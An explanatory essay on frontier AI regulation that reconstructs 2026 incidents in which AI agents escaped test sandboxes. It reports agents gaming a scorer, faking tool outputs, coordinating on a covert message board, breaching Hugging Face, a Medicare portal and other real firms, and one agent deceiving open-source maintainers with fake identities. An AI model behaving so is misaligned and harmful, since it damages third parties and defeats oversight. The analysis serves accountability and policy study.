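# Regulating frontier AI developers: should the law target companies' conduct or the technology?

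## What a rule can target: the model, its use or the company

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten such companies in the United States and puts the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

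The word "frontier" has two meanings in this debate. Toner and Fist, who ran a series of expert workshops on the subject in 2023, distinguished models at the current cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. The members of the first group change as the field advances, while the second group only grows. Legislators have not settled on one term. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, note that a 2023 American executive order used "dual-use foundation models", while the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and that the two terms are not synonyms.

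For some years the main disagreement was whether the law should regulate AI models or what people do with them. Then, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped confinement during internal testing and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a large platform that hosts AI models. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it the first cyber attack that AI had conceived, designed and executed. Other commentators blamed OpenAI. If they are right, that may be a reason for the law to bind companies and leave models and uses largely alone.

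### From training to release

A frontier developer begins by training a model. In pretraining, the developer's computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, so that the model becomes better at predicting the next fragment of text, using a collection that covers nearly the entire internet. In post-training, the developer corrects the model's behaviour with worked examples and human ratings, and increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Anyone who copies the final weights has the model, so a thief needs nothing else from the developer's research, and a developer that publishes the weights cannot take the model back.

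Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common legal threshold is 10^26 operations. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 20,000 such chips working together would take about 58 days.

Developers test a model both during and after training. They run some tests to find dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. They run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer system from which the model should have no route to the outside world.

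Internal deployment is the developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before any public release. Staff may have a model write code, help design its successor or watch the company's networks for intruders. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that privately uses a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. The danger in that case depends on both the model and the other systems, strategies and staff the developer combines with it. Release comes last, when the developer offers the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights.

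In the United States, the developer decides what to train, how tightly to seal a test environment, which employees and internal systems may use an unreleased model, and what test result would be bad enough to stop a release. No federal statute requires it to ask permission for any of this. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary and does not authorise mandatory licensing, as MeriTalk reports in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. What happens at release is less clear in practice than the order suggests. ARI, an advocacy group, complains in its blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria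 it has not specified. Testing and internal deployment happen earlier and out of public view, and the Hugging Face breach began at that stage.

### Three targets

**Model-based regulation** is triggered by a property of the model, usually the amount of computing used to train it. The best-known American example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, at least $100 million worth of computing. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

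**Use-based regulation** applies when someone uses an AI system in a particular way. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites an Illinois law against discriminatory AI in hiring. Such a law can cover an employer that sorts job applications with a small, cheap program, but not the developer of the world's most powerful model if nobody uses that model for hiring.

**Entity-based regulation** applies to a company because of some property of that company, and covers its activities as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, for example, that many American financial institutions face different requirements depending on their size, because a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. American drug law instead applies first to the particular drug, and a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does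 later.

Model-based rules came to rely on training compute for practical reasons. Toner and Fist observed in 2023 that compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define and verify. They also noted that a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers. Large training runs were also hard to hide. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could track the scarce chips and energy that such runs consume, and could use scaling laws (formulas fitted to past training runs) to predict roughly how capable the next model would be.

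That relationship has weakened. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better the more computing power it uses to do so. A threshold on training compute does not count this later computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini, a smaller version released alongside o1, would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It is also unclear how to count training compute, including whether repeated work counts twice when a developer restarts a crashed training run from an earlier point, and whether the total includes the computing used to produce artificial training data. Toner and Fist expected companies to exploit such gaps, as some bank customers do when they split a large payment into several to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

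Compute can still be useful as a first filter. The law often relies on rough proxies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that, but they argue that compute is becoming a worse proxy.

### Diagnosis and prescription

People arguing about the events of 2026 often make two claims together. The first is that the failures were mainly organisational, and that the company that built, tested and released the system was more at fault than the technology. Bitdefender, a security firm, took this view of the Hugging Face breach, holding OpenAI accountable because it failed to isolate its testing system. The second claim is that the law should therefore regulate companies' conduct in preference to models or their uses.

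The best place for a rule to catch a failure may not be where the failure starts. A careless laboratory can produce a dangerous medicine, yet drug law still puts its main checkpoint at the medicine. Someone could accept Bitdefender's whole account and want the same for AI. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models for review before release. In this case, such a review could have come too late, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

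The SC Media column *Humans are the real AI risk* describes the failures that worry security teams as clearly human, but it argues that regulators cannot write technical standards fast enough to keep up. It proposes instead that vendors be liable for foreseeable failures they chose not to address, that insurers price the risk, and that businesses deploying AI answer for their own carelessness. This liability would fall on companies and influence them through the fear of having to pay, but it would apply mostly after harm had occurred and would not specify in advance how a developer should run a test.

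The diagnosis may be only partly right. Platformer, a technology newsletter, argued after the breach that AI companies are responsible for how their models behave but do not fully control them. Hindustan Times' *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* traces the trouble to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training rewards in ways its developer did not intend, and concludes that rules alone will not solve it. On this view, a company could meet every legal duty and still lose control of a model. Good organisation would presumably make that rarer and easier to contain, which supports conduct rules, though less strongly than the diagnosis seems to.

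The prescription also depends on someone being able to say what the company should have done and check whether it did. In 2023 Toner and Fist doubted that regulators were ready for this, because best practice in managing frontier risks was immature and agencies had little expertise. They thought security requirements against model theft were closest to ready, since standards from other kinds of software would carry over. To get around this problem, Schuett and colleagues suggested starting with broad principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. That plan depends on their assumption that a regulator can judge a company's practices better than it can draft detailed rules for them.

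Much of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for entity-based rules would hold even if every incident of 2026 turned out to have a purely technical cause. They published it in July 2025, a year before the breach, and it rests largely on the claim that companies change more slowly than models do.

### Trigger, duty and sanction

"Model-based" and "entity-based" are loose labels, because a single rule has three parts and each can have a different target. The trigger is the condition that brings a company or model under the rule. The duty is what those covered must do. The sanction is what follows if they fail to do it, which may be a fine, an order or damages.

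A hypothetical rule requires any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to isolate all of its test environments, keep a log of every internal use of an unreleased model, and report any escape within 15 days. If a company does not comply, a regulator may forbid hospitals and banks from using its models until it does.

The trigger here is a property of a model. The duty falls on the whole company, so a developer that also has a dozen small models must report an escape by even the smallest of them. The sanction restricts uses. A rival that spends $2 billion a year on AI research but keeps each training run just under the threshold has no duty. If the trigger were instead annual research spending above $1 billion, the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statutory text, the law would cover the rival without any change to the duty or the sanction. Alternatively, the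 law could keep the original trigger and narrow the duty to testing the large model before sale, in which case the duty would no longer cover the small models or the logs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a model trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines a model trigger with duties on developers. It would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), those developers would have to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review.

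A law's definitions can matter as much as the thresholds that trigger it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out the terms of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill applies to a system if training it cost over $100 million in computing and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Covered companies would have to report incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test, with a model OpenAI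 had not released, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

### The position in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no US federal statute imposes safety duties on frontier developers. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. Two of the three speakers at the event did not expect a federal law within a year, and the third questioned how comprehensive any legislation would be. The FRONTIER Act has not passed, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. California (SB 53), New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier safety law. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable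 general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. ARI maintains that no law yet in force anywhere requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. Whether that is right depends on how much the duties in each of these statutes demand.

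## OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the dispute over who was at fault

The Hugging Face breach is unusually well documented, because two long reports of 26 August 2026 reconstruct it almost hour by hour. One is OpenAI's technical report, with a timeline that begins in April. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the models sent one another. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how its staff detected and handled the incident, so nearly everything known about the human decisions comes from OpenAI.

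### The test and the models

In July OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Each ExploitGym task gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to break in and bring back a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses such results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full capabilities, it switched off the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its commercial products.

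The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, and a research prototype of similar size that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained the prototype to persist at hard tasks and to collaborate with other agents. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the prototype.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. It placed them in separate containers and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared package server running Artifactory, a commercial product. That server could fetch files from outside for the agents.

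Many of the tasks had no solution because the flaw in the program could not yield the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

### From the package server to Hugging Face

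The earliest runs in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. About three hours later, agents reached an outside website through the package server. On 8 July agents also found that they could create folders on the server whose names other agents could read, and they began writing messages in the names. One agent with an impossible task asked for ideas on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

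Most of this traffic concerned ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, says that within four hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any ExploitGym task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those flags, but the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a second model to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, which OpenAI had not set up. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool outputs, all of which were small trials.

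The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents expected the platform to hold datasets related to their tasks, including records of earlier test runs. OpenAI describes the motive as a search for answers, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The two motives overlapped heavily. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or earlier records. An AI model produced these counts, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

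On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded data to read internal files and then run commands on its servers. Agents dropped other projects to help, and about 700 eventually took part. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server component to having administrative access across several clusters of machines.

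The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. One agent proposed a change to private source code, but it never reached a released product. On their way into Hugging Face's systems, agents also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and stored files in someone else's account at a service that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

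Most of the leading agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large batch of runs ended at once for reasons the investigators do not know. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Who told whom

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

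At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents in later test runs breaking into the company's internal systems. Nobody yet connected this with Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents took full control of one of OpenAI's servers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

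On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in the outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. Willison (2026) noted in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility through this exchange. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

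Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models nine days after the models first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

### The decisions that OpenAI's staff made

OpenAI acknowledges that it removed the safety classifiers on purpose. This choice is easy to defend, because a test of hacking ability is of little use if a filter blocks the hacking. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

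OpenAI also gave the agents brief, generic instructions instead of the fuller ones in its products, which tell a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the breach, it found that using the product versions of the instructions and surrounding software reduced attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI may have been able to include such instructions without spoiling the measurement, since an agent told to attack only the assigned program can still attack that program, though this is an inference. The instructions would not have been enough by themselves, because it took only one agent to find the credentials, and a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack would still have left seven.

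OpenAI relied on the package server for isolation, but before the incident many research workloads shared one credential for the server, which had indirect routes to the internet. OpenAI says its network controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time. The server's manufacturer did not know about several of the flaws that agents exploited, so OpenAI could not have installed fixes for those in advance. Whether OpenAI should still have expected the server to fail depends on what its staff already knew.

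Agents had been leaving notes for one another on the server since 12 May, and by 26 May they had used the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time.

OpenAI had systems that checked an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts, for signs of misbehaviour. It had used them mainly on its employees' coding agents and much less on research runs like these. It is well established that the technique existed and that OpenAI had not applied it where the breach began. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

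On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and the tests continued.

On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it and created their own account. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the specific flaw, withdrew the shared credential and started a clean copy. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders did not appreciate at the time that the message board existed or what the messages between agents meant. Yet its own responders had identified the board eight days before the server went offline.

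Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on several warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in both monitoring and governance. The dates and decisions support these descriptions, but the reasons for the decisions are less certain. OpenAI has not published what the on-call staff considered on 27 June, so any claim that commercial pressure or a research deadline drove the restart would be a guess. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

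The prototype was in training during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board and reach the internet through the package server. OpenAI later found that in one training run that contributed to the prototype, attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more frequent during training. Some of these attempts earned a reward, which made the model more likely to repeat them. OpenAI thinks that similar rewards for improvised communication probably made the agents more likely to think of the message board in July. If so, the weakness that staff noticed in May and left open also influenced the model that exploited it.

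### The word "rogue"

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the breach a "rogue AI incident", as many other accounts do. The economist Christian Catalini, the media researcher Hannes Cools and Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of AI systems, are among those who object that such language shifts blame from the company to its product. Readers told that an AI went rogue may assume it escaped despite the company's care, and may never ask who decided to restart the tests on 7 July.

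OpenAI's own accounts had an effect similar to that of the word "rogue" without using it. It headed its first disclosure *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which omits the fact that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names the models as the ones that circumvented controls and compromised systems. The technical report attributes the models' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages between agents. OpenAI contributed to all three. It chose a benchmark whose creators had warned about impossible tasks, trained the prototype to persist, and gave the agents a server on which they could write to one another.

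Casey Newton, the founder of Platformer, and Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, also hold OpenAI responsible, but reply that its models behaved in ways it did not intend. In their view, "rogue" describes how the models acted and does not settle who is responsible.

The transcripts give Newton and Hobbhahn good support. OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used anything else. Many agents noted in their chains of thought that an attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another considered emailing a researcher for access to a dataset. It asked the message board first and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person. At least one agent judged the activity malicious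 and refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

The agents' chains of thought openly described the activity as cheating and hacking, though it is unclear how much such text reveals about a model's inner workings. This contradicts part of an earlier account in Fortune (2026), which reported on 29 July that the models were not explicitly hacking Hugging Face and may not even have considered their work cheating. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to write the company's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His remark about motive is still consistent with the evidence, since the agents were trying to get a passing score and showed little interest in doing damage for its own sake.

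The behaviour also seems to extend beyond one company's mistakes. OpenAI says that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models, and Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that OpenAI regards the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment is the work of making a model pursue what its developers intend. OpenAI did that work, so the failure is still OpenAI's. But although any developer can stop a test, none yet knows how to align a model reliably.

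Critics of the word "rogue" are right to object when it implies that nobody could have foreseen the breach. OpenAI did not intend its agents to communicate or reach the internet, but some of its employees had seen them do both by the end of May, and its responders knew by 5 July that agents had taken over a shared server. The company therefore had good reason to expect further attempts, although an attack on Hugging Face in particular would have been hard to predict.

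### Would ordinary good practice have prevented it?

OpenAI repaired known flaws on 5 and 6 July, but the agents found another way out within about a day of the restart. Better patching might have limited the separate damage inside OpenAI on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux operating system to take over a server. It would not have closed the route to Hugging Face, because the agents got there through flaws in the package server that nobody had yet reported.

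Cutting the package server off from the internet would probably have worked. A developer can load a server with approved software in advance and block it from fetching anything else. An agent that took over such a server still couldn't use it to reach the internet, even if it had exploited a flaw nobody knew about. OpenAI did something close to this on 20 July, when it initially denied these workloads all outbound network access and then removed Artifactory from the environment. Isolating dangerous workloads from other networks is a standard security measure, and OpenAI itself lists it among the fundamentals that remain vital. However, some research tasks involve browsing the web or installing unusual software, and OpenAI would have had to move those elsewhere or give them up. Agents had also reached the internet in May through a separate service for fetching web pages, so thorough isolation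 would have had to cover that service too.

Delaying the restart would certainly have stopped this attack in the form it took, because the agents that carried it out came from runs launched on or after 7 July. But a delay alone might only have postponed a similar attack. OpenAI would also have needed to use the time well, most obviously by finding out how the agents had gained control of the server. That would have led investigators to the message board, which some of their colleagues had already seen. This required no scientific advance, only a rule that tests stay off until someone has explained the compromise, and a way for the responders' findings to reach whoever approved the restart.

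The decision of 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it may have at the time. Scanning a network is normal behaviour for an agent in a hacking test, and the person on call had to judge whether this agent was just doing its job in the wrong place. By 5 July that excuse no longer applied, because the agents had administrator control of a server that was never one of their targets.

Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away much of the motive, judging by how often they came up on the message board. But OpenAI could not drop every task that no model had solved, because some may have been possible but very hard, and very hard tasks show when a new model has become more dangerous. Someone would have had to check each unsolved task to see whether it was possible.

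The evidence supports the claim that the failure was mainly organisational, at least for this breach. Good isolation or a more cautious restart would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face even if they had behaved just as badly. The reverse is also partly true, since better-behaved models would have stayed in a leaky test environment without attacking anyone. But OpenAI could have isolated the agents properly in July, whereas it was still trying to understand their behaviour in August.

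Organisational fixes may also become less reliable. The agents found new flaws, shared them within hours and tried many routes at once, so a single configuration error could let them out. OpenAI now advises companies to assume that any one control may fail and to use several independent ones. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the breach a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

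## Similar incidents at other developers, and how late they were disclosed

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own test records for similar cases and found three. By mid-September, Meta and Google had also acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies during security tests, and a British government institute had reported that models it was testing had attacked real people. These cases are a better test of the organisational diagnosis than a single breach because the organisations and their precautions differed.

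### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, covers a review of 141,006 test runs. Six runs went wrong, making up three incidents at three organisations. Four of the runs hit the same organisation, and the other two each hit a different one. Hindustan Times' *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?* gives six occasions, which counts the runs rather than the incidents.

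All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, with the flag hidden in a fictional company's computers. Irregular, a security-testing firm, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular. It acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand, or watching the logs in real time, would have helped expose the problem sooner. Anthropic's prompt also did not limit where the models could look for the flag.

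Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. In four runs it attacked that company, taking credentials and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it carried on even after it eventually recognised that the company was real.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers install code. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried to get a phone number, and then money to pay for one, before finding a free email provider that worked. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner, from which the model stole credentials. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then convinced itself that the internet was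 fake, partly because the year on the machines was 2026.

The third model, an unreleased research prototype, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It worked out that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. That seems fair for the third incident, since a model told it is offline has some reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, because the open connection explains how the model reached a real company but not why it continued the attack once it knew the company was real.

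### One contractor, four developers

OpenAI announced on 4 August that its models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Meta confirmed a similar breach the next day, and Google confirmed three on 18 September.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario behind much of this, a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers made up a company name without noticing that it matched a real web domain, and the test machines had internet access. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours for a round of testing with thousands of simulations. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, which made them easy to miss.

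Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters (2026). But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the test environments had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If that is true, the developers share the blame, because a client that orders a hacking test should know whether the test is online.

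The models' behaviour also contributed to the incidents. Irregular says its instructions gave the internal addresses where the target could be found, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. In the other runs, they targeted the real domain without being told to. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also changed its victim's internal systems. Google's Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details it found in public repositories in the other two. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports Google's claim that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini, so outsiders cannot easily check this.

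Irregular says that the disclosures all concern one scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. Irregular's claim also conflicts with Anthropic's account that each of the three incidents involved a different scenario.

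### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. In July it tested seven models in a total of 122 runs on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in ten of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of these agents escaped containment, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without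 going beyond its limits.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the task. It created fake identities to vouch for the code and sent deceptive emails to the project's maintainers. When another user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. According to the technical report, which Willison excerpts, the agent then planned to delay a supportive comment from a second fake account by a few minutes so that it would look independent. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

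AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But the faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behavior, because in some runs agents behaved this way even with the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

### How much the technology explains

Hindustan Times suggests that after four such cases, people may wonder whether the problem lies with AI itself. AISI's experience is the main support for that suggestion. AISI sells no model, and it deliberately allowed open internet access, so a flaw in the sandbox cannot explain what happened.

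Its figures also allow a rough comparison of models in similar conditions. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. This difference suggests that the set-up was not the only cause. But the comparison is weakened because most of the actions came from one agent's long campaign, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, and less capable models may have been unable to attempt such attacks.

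One reply is that these cases are less independent than they look. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI (in its August disclosure) all used the same contractor. The testers also used similar methods, setting hard hacking tasks and removing the filters that customers' versions have. AISI says its choices about internet access and classifiers were common practice in the field. Short turnarounds gave testers little time to check their work, and everyone wanted realistic results. Models instructed to break into a company, without clear limits on how, will sometimes break into the wrong company.

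This explains much of the pattern in the hacking tests, but not why models differed within the same test. It also suggests that a law that covered only frontier developers would miss some of the organisations that made mistakes. Irregular is a contractor, and AISI is part of a government. The law could cover Irregular by making developers responsible for their outside testers, but AISI chose its own test conditions, so it would need a separate rule.

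### The Medicare portal

The reply does not work for an incident in Australia, because OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine, not to take a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file.

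OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the Australian government rated the impact as low. But the incident is better evidence of a problem in the technology than most of the hacking tests are, because nobody had told the agent to attack anything. OpenAI's choices still exposed the portal, since it ran the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and did not stop the agent when it kept going despite the portal's refusals.

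OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. The company told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. Staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

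At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company should have told those affected much sooner. He said it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

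### How long disclosure took

Irregular told all the relevant developers in late July, according to its statement in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*. Some dates for several other incidents remain unpublished.

| Incident (2026) | Event | Detection | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 9–13 July (on its servers from 11 July) | Hugging Face by 13 July; OpenAI linked it to its models on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | OpenAI; Willison |
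| Claude models and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached by 30 July) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's test | Not published | By late July | Not published | 4 August | Axios |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Not published | By late July | Not published | 5 August, after a press report | Reuters |
| Gemini and three companies | May | Late July | Date not published | 18 September, after press questions | Gulf News |
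| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub, the code-hosting site, before 4 August | 4 August | AISI |
| OpenAI agent and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government | Information Age |
| OpenAI agents and RubyGems, a software registry | May | Not published | Not published | September, by outside researchers | Willison |
| OpenAI agents on public wikis | From 11 May | Not published | Not published | September, by outside researchers | Willison |
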